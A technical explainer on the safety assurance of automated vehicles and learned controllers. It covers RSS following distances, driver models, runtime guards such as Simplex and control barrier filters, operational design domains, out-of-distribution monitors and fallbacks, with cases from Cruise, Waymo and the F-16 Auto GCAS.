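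Two of these models use fixed numbers from the regulation and react to the time to collision, which is the time until the cars would touch if both kept their current speed and course. The first brakes at 6 m/s², 0.35 seconds after the time to collision falls below a threshold that depends on speed. The second, called the careful and competent driver, starts braking 0.6 seconds after the time to collision falls below 2 seconds and builds up to 7.59 m/s². The other two models are RSS and a "fuzzy" model that starts braking early and gently.

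De Gelder and Op den Camp took their scenarios from drone recordings of German motorways. They ran each scenario ten times, with the following car starting between 0.2 and 2 seconds behind. In 4,820 simulations of a front car slowing down, the models crashed this often:

| Model | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Fixed braking at 6 m/s² | 2,202 |
| Careful and competent driver | 1,303 |
| Fuzzy model | 15 |
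| RSS | 6 |

The first two models do so badly because the time to collision ignores the front car's braking. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s with a gap of 40.5 m, and the front car brakes at 6 m/s². The time to collision is infinite at first because the speeds are equal, and it takes about 2.2 seconds to fall to 2 seconds. By then the front car has lost more than half its speed, and the careful and competent driver waits another 0.6 seconds.

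Many of the simulations started with gaps far shorter than a careful driver would leave, so the totals do not show how often such a driver would crash on real roads. The models' collision counts differed much less when another car cut in, ranging from 266 to 538 in 3,620 simulations. De Gelder and Op den Camp did not try to establish which model best represents a skilled human. But if a driver model crashes often, it sets an easy standard, because a system that crashes in the same situations can be excused.

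*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found that the choice of driver model changed whether 24% of simulated collisions counted as preventable. The collisions were generated to test automated cars, and each was assessed with three models. RSS classified 97.1% of them as preventable, the fuzzy model 88.7%, and a version of the careful and competent driver 79.7%. Under all three models, 73.8% were preventable and 2.2% were unpreventable.

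### Taking the values from real traffic

IEEE, an engineering association, tried to standardize such assumptions in IEEE 2846, published in 2022. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the standard lists a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users may move in common situations. For a car following another, the assumption to set is how hard the front car may brake. For a car passing a pedestrian who is about to cross, there are more assumptions to set, including how fast the pedestrian may move and turn. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions* (2024) describes ways to find values for these assumptions, update them as a situation develops, and validate them.

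An obvious way to set a limit is to record traffic and use the most extreme behaviour observed. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) did this with almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the front vehicle was 2.01 m/s². Cyclists braked slightly harder, at up to 2.46 m/s².

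These values would be dangerous as limits for a real car. With b_max at 2.01 m/s² and the rear car's values from Koopman's example, the original RSS formula gives a safe gap of zero at 50 km/h, and the corrected formula gives 1.4 m. If the front car braked at 8 m/s², as any modern car can on a dry road, the rear car would need a gap of about 15 m.

The sample is also too small to show that harder braking is rare. Even if the 328 cases were independent, a developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that it happens in fewer than about one case in 110. On the German motorways, de Gelder and Op den Camp found that the front vehicle braked harder than 2 m/s² in 482 of the 20,351 cases where it slowed down (2.4%). A limit taken from the campus would therefore fail in about one in 42 such cases on a motorway. The most extreme value in a recording depends mainly on the recording's length and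 location, so physical capability is a safer basis for b_max than observed behaviour.

Some drivers also follow more closely than the rules allow. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) checked 14.3 million data points from Waymo's traffic recordings against a safety-distance rule. Just over half of the drivers kept to it strictly, and most of the rest broke it only slightly, though some of the apparent violations were errors in the recorded data. The rule differs from the RSS formula, so the result does not show how many drivers keep an RSS distance.

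The proof for an automated car depends only on the car in front, so it still holds when other drivers follow closely behind. But close following increases the danger from behind when the automated car brakes hard to restore its own gap. *OnCue* (2026) trained driving models in simulation to avoid hazards hidden from view. In ordinary traffic, the trained models often slowed down or stopped, and the cars behind ran into them. Those cars were replaying recorded journeys and could not react, so the researchers repeated the test with followers that could brake at up to 3.4 m/s², the rate that US road designers assume. Fewer collisions occurred, but some remained possible because the models sometimes slowed more sharply than the followers could.

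Under the study's fault rule, the following car was at fault in these collisions, so the models' record of at-fault crashes hardly changed. RSS would normally assign fault the same way. A developer who counts only the crashes that RSS attributes to the automated car could therefore make it brake more and more sharply without noticing the added collisions.

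## Guards that override a learned controller

The guard that Hasuo recommends for keeping a safe gap is an example of runtime assurance. A guard checks the learned controller while it runs and overrides it when the controller is about to break a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes two main designs. One switches to a different controller, and the other changes the learned controller's command as little as possible.

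### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers call the switching design the Simplex architecture. It repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as a speed and a steering angle.
2. A monitor predicts where the machine would be after carrying out the command.
3. The monitor checks whether a simple, verified backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there.
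4. If it could, the command goes to the motors. If not, the backup takes over.
5. The backup stays in control until the machine meets a separate condition for switching back.

The third step is necessary because a machine that has not broken any limit can already be unable to avoid breaking one. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car travelling at 100 mph two feet from a wall has not hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, but this becomes intractable for complicated machines. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup's manoeuvre at every step, but the prediction gets less accurate the further ahead it goes.

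Even the backup can be a black box if the monitor simulates every manoeuvre. The monitor accepts a backup plan only if the simulation ends somewhere safe. If the backup later fails to produce an acceptable new plan, the machine follows the last plan that passed.

A guard also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If it did so as soon as the danger had passed, the learned controller might repeat the command that triggered the override, and control would switch back and forth between the two. Eberhart and colleagues, who use the RSS distance as their switching rule, therefore return control only once the car exceeds that distance by some margin.

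Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a Simplex guard on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. The backup was a conventional path-following controller with two settings, and it returned control once the robot was well inside the region where the proof shows that it recovers. The team deliberately injected faults into the main controller. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, it was enough to look 0.05 seconds ahead, and the robot stayed within the limit in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot, driving in circles, the results were very different:

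| Look-ahead | Largest distance from path | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.4 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 2.3 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 1.1 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.7 m | 70 | 0 |

The proof was valid for its equations, but those equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. The look-ahead is therefore another hand-set parameter, and the team had to find its value by experiment.

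They then used the guard with a learned controller, a network trained to imitate a person driving the robot. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the guard intervened about once per run over three runs, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. The guard rarely interfered, though three runs provide little evidence about rare failures.

### Changing the command as little as possible

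A safety filter does not hand over to another controller. At each moment it solves a small optimisation problem, in which u_des is the command the learned controller wants and u is the command the motors receive:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to dh/dt + α·h ≥ 0

Here h measures how far the machine is from its limit, and it must not fall below zero. The condition limits how fast h can shrink, in proportion to its current value. If the machine can always satisfy the condition, h is called a control barrier function. The hand-set parameter α determines how late and how sharply the filter intervenes.

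Suppose a robot is approaching a wall at speed v, and h is its distance d from the wall. The distance shrinks at rate v, so the condition becomes

v ≤ α·d

With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may travel at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 m away and 1 m/s when it is 2 m away. If the learned controller requests 3 m/s at a distance of 4 m, the filter reduces the speed to 2 m/s. If the controller requests 1 m/s, the filter changes nothing. Even if the controller always requests full speed, the distance shrinks as

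d(t) = d₀·e^(−0.5t)

so the robot's speed falls towards zero along with the distance, and it never arrives at speed.

Now suppose the sensor overestimates the distance to the wall by 3 m. The filter then allows a speed of 0.5 × (d + 3), which is 1.5 m/s at the wall, where d is zero. Starting from 10 m away, the robot hits the wall at that speed after about 2.9 seconds. According to the logged sensor readings, it never exceeded its speed limit.

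Engineers can protect the robot by subtracting the largest expected error from every reading. But if they subtract 3 m and the sensor is accurate, the robot can never get closer than 3 m to the wall.

The example also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. To follow the limit from 10 m away, it has to brake at 2.5 m/s². If its brakes manage only 1 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop from 5 m/s and hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s, even with a perfect sensor. An extra speed cap of 2 m/s would solve this, because the limit drops below 2 m/s only in the last 4 m, where following it takes no more than 1 m/s² of braking. For more complicated machines, Hobbs and colleagues think the main difficulty of this method is finding a large set of states in which the machine can always obey the filter.

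They recommend filters where smooth control matters, since a Simplex switch can be abrupt, but Jäger and colleagues chose Simplex partly because filters can make commands flicker near a limit. Both can be right, because a filter responds smoothly when its readings change smoothly. If the distance reading jumps by 20 cm, though, the robot's speed limit jumps by 10 cm/s. A filter may also find no command that satisfies its conditions, so it still needs a backup.

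### Retraining the model behind the guard

As with a speed cap, the safety case could be based on the guard, so developers could retrain or replace the learned controller without redoing the safety case. Hobbs and colleagues present this as a major benefit, but add that a guard should increase confidence in a controller and cannot replace all other evidence about it.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when this promise holds. They assume the worst about the learned controller, which may know the true state of the world, exploit the guard's errors and change in the middle of a run. Their guarantee still holds if the guard meets these conditions:

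- Every command passes through the guard.
- The guard calculates the whole set of allowed commands without trusting anything that the learned controller reports.
- With high probability, the set contains no unsafe command.
- A verified backup takes over if the controller requests anything outside the set.

In the wall example, the set contains every speed up to 0.5d. The guard blocks any higher speed, however often the controller requests it.

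Wan and colleagues point out that a widely used kind of guard works differently. It tests each proposed command separately, for instance with a learned model or a simulation, and has a small chance of passing an unsafe one. Suppose this chance is 5%, and a planner keeps proposing manoeuvres until one passes. If all of the proposals are unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k proposals passes is

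1 − 0.95ᵏ

If a guard's test has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each unsafe proposal, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty. Many modern planners generate several options or retry after a rejection, so this can happen even if the planner isn't malicious. If the test errs on either all of the proposals or none of them, the chance stays at 5%, while in the worst case it reaches 100% after twenty proposals. With a guard of this kind, a new planner that offers more options can make the system less safe even if the guard hasn't changed.

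The guarantee can also fail if the guard skips its check whenever the learned controller reports high confidence, because a badly trained controller can report high confidence all the time and never be checked.

For a guard that meets the conditions, Wan and colleagues prove a bound for a whole run:

P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η

Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the range the guard allows for, as when a wall is closer than the sensor's stated error permits. εₜ is the chance that the calculation at step t wrongly approves a command that is unsafe for some state in that range. It is zero if the guard uses ordinary deterministic code. η is the chance that the assumptions behind the backup's proof fail, for example because the brakes are worse than expected. The bound has no term for the learned controller.

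The proof is short and convincing, but engineers still have to make Γ small. They cannot do this by estimating each quantity separately with 95% confidence. If a guard tracks 13 quantities this way and the errors are independent, all 13 are within their ranges only 51% of the time.

The result also covers only one guard. Aircraft may have several, which can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical danger first, so an aircraft about to hit the ground might pull up and leave its permitted area.

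### Guards that rely on learned perception

If a network estimates the distance to the wall, the guarantee covers only the planner, because retraining the network can change Γ and engineers then have to redo that part of the safety case.

A detector's measured error rate may no longer apply after engineers replace the planner. If the new planner follows lorries more closely, for example, the detector receives different images from those it received when its errors were measured. Wan and colleagues raise this problem for statistical methods calibrated on the journeys of one particular system.

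Separating the guard from the learned controller is even harder with an end-to-end model, because one network does both the perception and the planning. The guard then needs its own source of information, such as radar, but radar cannot provide the information needed to apply a rule about pedestrians.

Another approach is to make explicit how uncertain the learned perception is. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) does this for a simulated aircraft on a taxiway. A network sorts each camera image into one of 15 combinations of position and heading, and a statistical calibration step accounts for its mistakes. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues similarly want perception components to report their uncertainty, and to output "unknown" when they cannot identify something, so that they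 do not pass guesses to later components as facts.

There is a limit to what any guard can achieve with ambiguous data. Suppose a certain speed is safe on a dry road but not on black ice, and the two look similar to the car's sensors. Let u be the chance that the guard allows this speed on the dry road and r the chance that it allows it on ice. Let δ measure how different the sensor data are in the two cases, from 0 for indistinguishable to 1 for completely distinct. The guard's decision depends only on the data, so

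u ≤ r + δ

If δ is 0.1 and the guard allows the speed 90% of the time on dry roads, it must also allow it at least 80% of the time on ice. If engineers reduce the rate on ice to 1%, the guard can allow the speed at most 11% of the time on dry roads. Wan and colleagues prove that no guard can avoid this trade-off. Developers can keep the car off the road in freezing weather, limit it to speeds that are safe on both surfaces, or use the fallback whenever no such speed exists, but each option reduces permissiveness.

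### Guards in flight

The best evidence on such guards comes from one that overrides human pilots. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path an F-16 would follow in a standard recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. In May 2016, a student pilot flying over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

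The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. According to AFRL, flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Popular Science describes two cases over Nevada in which the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft.

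A pilot's brain is no easier to interpret than a neural network, so this is strong evidence that a simple guard can protect a machine from a controller its designers do not understand. But protecting an aircraft from hitting the ground is easier than protecting a car, because the ground stays still and the system has a map of it. The guard also needs no learned perception.

The designers tried to avoid needless interventions. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on these flights, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a recovery. It doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling. Pilots can also turn it off, and one pilot thought a single false pull-up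 would probably make them do so.

The evidence on guarded neural networks in aviation is much thinner. Boeing developed an experimental taxiing system in which a network tracks a runway's centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues found several kinds of failure in a flight simulator and removed some by retraining. Collins Aerospace's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) instead adds monitors that can switch from the network to a safe alternative, on the grounds that nobody can trace the network's code to requirements. Cofer reports in that paper that the demonstration system stayed safe despite defects in the network. Collins Aerospace explains that these defects were simulated, so the demonstration mainly shows that the guard handles faults its designers had chosen.

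Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a later demonstration in which a network plans a route around another aircraft. A conventional planner produces an alternative, and the guard predicts the outcome of both plans and selects one. The tests included a deliberately defective network. Researchers found a real defect of this kind when they mathematically checked a Boeing collision-avoidance network, which failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

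Ancel (2024) describes NASA drone flight tests in which the guard ran independently of an uncertified autopilot, and either the guard or a pilot could start the emergency manoeuvre. For crewed test aircraft, engineers still want a human backup to the guard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes a hypothetical formation flight in which a guard prevents a neural network from causing a collision. The plan allows only daytime flights that the team has already simulated, with a safety pilot ready to take control at any moment.

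### Guards on the road

Waymo's crash rates describe the whole car, so they do not show how much its path-checking layer contributes.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, measured the effect of a guard separately, but only in simulation. They inserted faulty instructions, such as skipping a required stop or driving through a closed area. A Simplex guard that checked only for physical dangers caught none of these faults, and 44% of journeys succeeded, the same as with no guard. When the guard also checked whether the car could still complete its journey, the success rate rose to 73%.

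The remaining 30 failures were mostly due to the backup. It had taken over in all 30 cases but could not prevent the failure, and in 24 the car also broke a basic safety limit. The backup could only slow down and follow the lane, which was often not enough in dense traffic. A guard therefore has to switch while its backup can still handle the situation, as the third step of Simplex requires.

Tsai and Hariri also found that, in journeys without inserted faults, the guard rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. The success rates in this test are all multiples of one sixth, so the test probably included very few journeys.

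Even a far lower error rate would be a problem for emergency braking. A guard that checks 20 times a second, like the one on Jäger's robot, makes 72,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million wrongly triggers the brakes, the car brakes for no reason about once every 14 hours. If the car needs the guard once in 1,000 hours, there are about 72 false alarms for every real one, and each false alarm carries some risk of a crash from behind. Engineers could require five alarms in a row before the car brakes, which would remove most isolated errors. But this would delay braking by 0.2 seconds in a real emergency, and a car at 25 m/s travels 5 m in that time.

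## Defining the operating conditions and noticing when they are left

The guarantees behind following distances and guards hold only under stated conditions, such as brakes that achieve at least 0.6 g. Developers record the conditions for a whole vehicle in its operational design domain (ODD). Ryan and McDermid's *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* quotes the SAE standard, which defines the ODD as the conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function".

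Under this definition, the ODD records the conditions in which developers intend the car to operate, so a car can be inside its ODD and still be unsafe. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) instead uses the term for the conditions in which using the learned components does not endanger the system. Developers can quickly list the conditions they intend, but they can only estimate which conditions are safe.

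### Four sets that are easy to confuse

Suppose the ODD of a robotaxi is city streets with speed limits up to 40 mph, by day or night, in any weather except snow. Four situations show how the ODD can differ from the training data, from the design envelope and from the conditions that the car handles safely:

| Situation | In the ODD | Like the training data | In the design envelope | Handled safely |
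|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow on an empty street | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person in a dark coat beside a hedge at dusk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power line lying across the road | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Person in an inflatable dinosaur costume | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Test drivers recorded plenty of snow, and the engineers studied it before they excluded it, but the car would have coped with light snow. The training images include many people in dark coats, yet the detector misses this one. The engineers have no pictures of fallen power lines, but they anticipated them and wrote a rule to stop for anything lying across the lane. Nobody anticipated the costume, but the car brakes for it because it is large and solid. Any two of the four columns differ in at least one row.

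*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Its operational design domain required clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a cone-shaped approach zone that begins 3 nautical miles out. The team checked 12,212 synthetic training images against the cone, found that only 64% came from inside it, and discarded the rest before training.

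Ryan and McDermid think the limits of what a neural network can handle may not match any human category, because people describe conditions in terms such as fog and junctions while the network processes arrays of numbers. For example, one detector labelled a piece of street art as a bus. They would put less effort into adding to the list of human-described conditions and more into probing the trained model to find out where it works, though they are unsure how feasible this is.

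### Writing the list

ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for specifying ODDs, sorts conditions into three groups. Scenery covers fixed things such as road types, junctions, bridges and tunnels. Environmental conditions cover weather, light, dust and radio connections. Dynamic elements cover other traffic and the car's own speed. Developers give a permitted range or value for each condition, such as rain up to 10 mm an hour. Some write these limits in a form that software can read. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) uses a configuration language for this.

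The list also needs a default for conditions it doesn't mention. Allowing them by default puts a flooded road inside the ODD until someone excludes it, while forbidding them means the car has to stop for any unlisted condition, such as a mattress in the road.

Combinations of conditions are a bigger problem than single conditions. An ODD with 20 conditions, each with five possible values, takes only 100 entries to write down. But it allows 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion, and testing each for one minute would take about 180 million years. Testers can settle for covering every pair of values from different conditions. There are 4,750 such pairs, and each test drive covers 190, so a few dozen well-chosen drives can cover them all. But some dangers arise only when more than two conditions coincide. For example, a car might drive into a flood only when there is heavy rain, a dip in the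 road, a blocked drain and a speed limit of 40 mph. There are about 3 million combinations of values from four different conditions.

A list of separate ranges also cannot show how one condition depends on another. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) give the example of an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on the weather and visibility. They consider many such relationships almost impossible to define in advance, especially those involving the weather.

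### Deriving the ODD from records

In January 2026, Christensen and colleagues proposed calculating the ODD from records of operation instead. Each record is a point xᵢ with one coordinate per condition, such as altitude or speed. The method puts a smooth bump on each point, which has height 1 at the point itself and falls towards zero further away:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ · (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

Σᵢ sets the width of the bump. The method makes bumps wide where records lie close together and narrow around isolated ones. It then combines them into a single score for any situation x:

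α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ(1 − αᵢ(x))

If two nearby records each give a new situation 0.6 and all others give it zero, its score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A situation belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Developers use held-back records to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of legitimate situations. If they also have records of conditions that should be outside the ODD, the method shrinks the nearby bumps until those conditions score close to zero.

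Christensen and colleagues tested this method on two experimental components of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres, whose true operational design domains (ODDs) were known. More than 99% of the situations the method accepted were inside the ODD. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of legitimate records, it accepted only 59% of the test situations inside the true ODD for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one, because the records did not cover the rest.

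A simpler method is to draw the convex hull of the records, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. In a test that removed one region from the vertical component's ODD, the hull wrongly included 55% of the points in that region. The new method wrongly included 4%, or 0.6% when it had examples from the region.

The method treats gaps in the data cautiously, but Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that it shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If a fleet had often driven through shallow floods unharmed, the derived ODD would include flooded roads. It would also exclude an easy road that no car had used. They intend the method to support expert-written lists of operating conditions. It seems most useful for finding combinations of conditions that such a list permits but the fleet has never encountered.

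### Checking for an exit

The simplest monitors measure a condition and compare it with the list of operating conditions. A car can check its position against a map and read its speedometer, clock and rain sensor. Engineers can trace and verify these rules like any other code, but the rules cover only what the car can measure. Dario and colleagues could check the aircraft's position and angle against the approach cone, but they could not check for the clear weather their ODD required, because the image data came with no weather records.

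Torfah and Seshia train a monitor to predict, from a sequence of the system's observations, whether the system is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD). They search for cases the monitor gets wrong and use them to refine it. A prediction leaves some time to react, whereas a simple rule may trigger only after the system has left the ODD. Like a novelty detector, though, the monitor is itself a learned component.

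Other monitors do not use the list and instead detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data. Dario and colleagues built a basic one from four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, number of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixels are. The monitor learns the usual range of each property from the training images and rejects any image with an extreme value. They also built a monitor that compares the runway network's internal activity with the patterns that accompanied correct answers in training.

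They tried all three on 2,212 new images. The network was wrong on 20% of them, under a strict rule that its box and the true box must overlap by at least 70%. Dividing the paper's results by the numbers of wrong and right answers gives these shares:

| What the monitor checks | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle (the ODD) | 23% | 20% |
| Likeness to the training images | 20% | 19% |
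| Activity inside the network | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same figure in both columns, and the first two monitors do barely better. This is a slightly unfair test of the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the cone even if the network gets them right. But a landing system that discards 39% of its good answers and still passes on half of the bad ones is not much use, and Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too much for safety-critical systems.

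### Why unfamiliar and unsafe are different

Dario and colleagues altered their test images and showed that a monitor for unfamiliar images can reject images the network gets right and miss ones it gets wrong. When they added a medium amount of fog, the monitor rejected 79% of the images, although the network still got 74% of the foggy images right. A medium frosted-glass blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, to 39%, but it hardly changed the four properties that the monitor measures, so the monitor caught only 16% of the errors.

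Better novelty detectors can still miss errors on familiar material. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) used everyday photographs to test whether monitors could detect when an object detector had missed a person. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, three standard out-of-distribution methods scored between 52.5 and 54.3. A monitor trained on labelled examples of the detector's own misses scored 92.9.

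With false alarms set at 5%, the new monitor raised the share of people found from 64.3% in all photographs to 84.5% in those it accepted. In the accepted photographs, the detector still missed about one person in six without warning. On photographs of rain, snow and fog, the monitor raised the share only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with standard methods favours their own, because the standard methods did not use labelled failures. A simpler monitor that did use them reached 69.1% on the everyday photographs, so the labels explain only part of the gain.

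*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) had already argued for judging monitors by the model's errors. It defines the scope of a model f as the inputs on which f is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = correct answer for x}

An ideal monitor rejects everything outside D_f and nothing else. Retraining the model changes D_f, so the ideal monitor changes too. Unlike a speed cap, such a monitor needs new evidence after every software release.

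The model's own confidence is a poor guide to whether the system is still within its operating conditions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that an image can look valid and produce a confident answer even though the network has not picked up the features it needs, such as those of the runway. The paper proposes checking for these features inside the network and discarding the answer if they are missing.

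In their October 2025 review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli criticize researchers who treat "out of distribution" as meaning "unsafe". They also warn that results depend heavily on which unfamiliar examples the tester chooses. One detector in the review was over 90% accurate even on unfamiliar images that closely resembled the training data, but it relied on the names of the unfamiliar categories, which nobody can supply for hazards they have not thought of.

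Hodge and colleagues want developers to specify a detection rate together with the false-alarm rate at which the monitor must achieve it. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal. *RAPT* (2026) tested monitors for humanoid robots and allowed false alarms in only 0.5% of runs, because a robot that keeps stopping for no reason is useless. Under this limit, several monitors that had separated normal from abnormal runs reasonably well overall detected far fewer abnormal runs.

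### Handing over to a driver

A Level 3 car can respond to leaving its ODD by asking the driver to take over. UN Regulation 157 normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop. A car at 130 km/h covers 361 m in that time. This is enough warning for the end of a mapped motorway, which the car can anticipate minutes ahead. But if a flooded lane comes into view at 150 m, the car reaches it in about four seconds, and a driver who has been reading may not have looked up by then. The car has to handle the flooded lane without the driver, even though the lane is outside its ODD.

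The monitor also takes time to detect a change. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes one that looks for a lasting rise in the errors of a model that predicts how other road users will move. The more strictly engineers limit its false alarms, the longer it takes to detect a real change. If detection takes two seconds longer, a car at 130 km/h travels another 72 m.

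At Level 2, the driver is supposed to notice the problem without being prompted. Ryan and McDermid warn engineers against assuming that a network has difficulty in the same conditions as people do, and the warning applies to drivers as well. A driver expects trouble in fog and pays attention. If the network works in fog but fails in a scene that looks easy on a clear afternoon, the driver has no reason to be ready.

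### Stopping as a fallback

A Level 4 car cannot rely on a driver to take over, so its fallback must end in what the SAE standard calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The best place to stop depends on the car's surroundings. A hard shoulder is usually safer than a traffic lane, and a level crossing is among the worst places to stop.

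Researchers often test whether a monitor detects a problem without testing how the system then responds. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes an automated vehicle's monitors, which recognised unfamiliar scenes and disagreements between perception models, but the researchers had not yet validated the automatic switch to the fallback. Two cases in San Francisco show how a fallback can fail.

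On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car followed its programmed response of pulling over to clear the lane. In doing so, it dragged her about 6 m, at up to about 7 mph, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash.

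Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes, and the SAE standard's example of a fallback includes it. But it is safe only if nobody is under or beside the car, and the car has to determine this just after a crash, when its perception of its surroundings is least reliable. An ODD monitor would not have helped, because a city street at night was well within the permitted conditions. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles, so road testing was unlikely to reveal the fault. A more cautious rule is for the car to stay put after any contact until a person has checked, but it would then block the lane after every minor scrape.

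The other fallback failed because too many cars used it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo said they had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm its interpretation of the situation, then waits for the answer. There were so many requests that the answers came late. According to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), robotaxis blocked city streets and Waymo paused the service.

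A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. If each of 800 cars asks for help once every four hours and each answer takes 30 seconds, fewer than two people can handle the average load. If a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, the same fleet needs 80 people. Waiting for advice is a safe fallback for one car on a normal day, but a company that bases its staffing on normal days assumes that the cars' problems are independent. That assumption fails when all the cars meet the same unusual condition, as it does for backup programs that fail on the same difficult inputs.

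### The flood recall of 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that the flood swept it away. Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles with a fifth- or sixth-generation driving system capable of driverless operation.

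The car recognised the danger but responded wrongly, so a detector for unfamiliar inputs would not have helped. The software may have slowed the car instead of stopping it because stopping on a fast road risks a crash from behind, but Waymo left the filing's section on the cause blank.

The interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain (ODD). On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required Waymo to file an amended report describing the permanent remedy, which was still under development.

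The car cannot look up the depth of the water in advance, so these restrictions depend on rain and location and can leave flooded roads open. Later in May, a storm in Atlanta flooded streets before the National Weather Service had issued a warning. An empty Waymo drove into the water and got stuck for about an hour, according to Engadget's *Waymos in Atlanta and San Antonio keep driving into flooded roads*.

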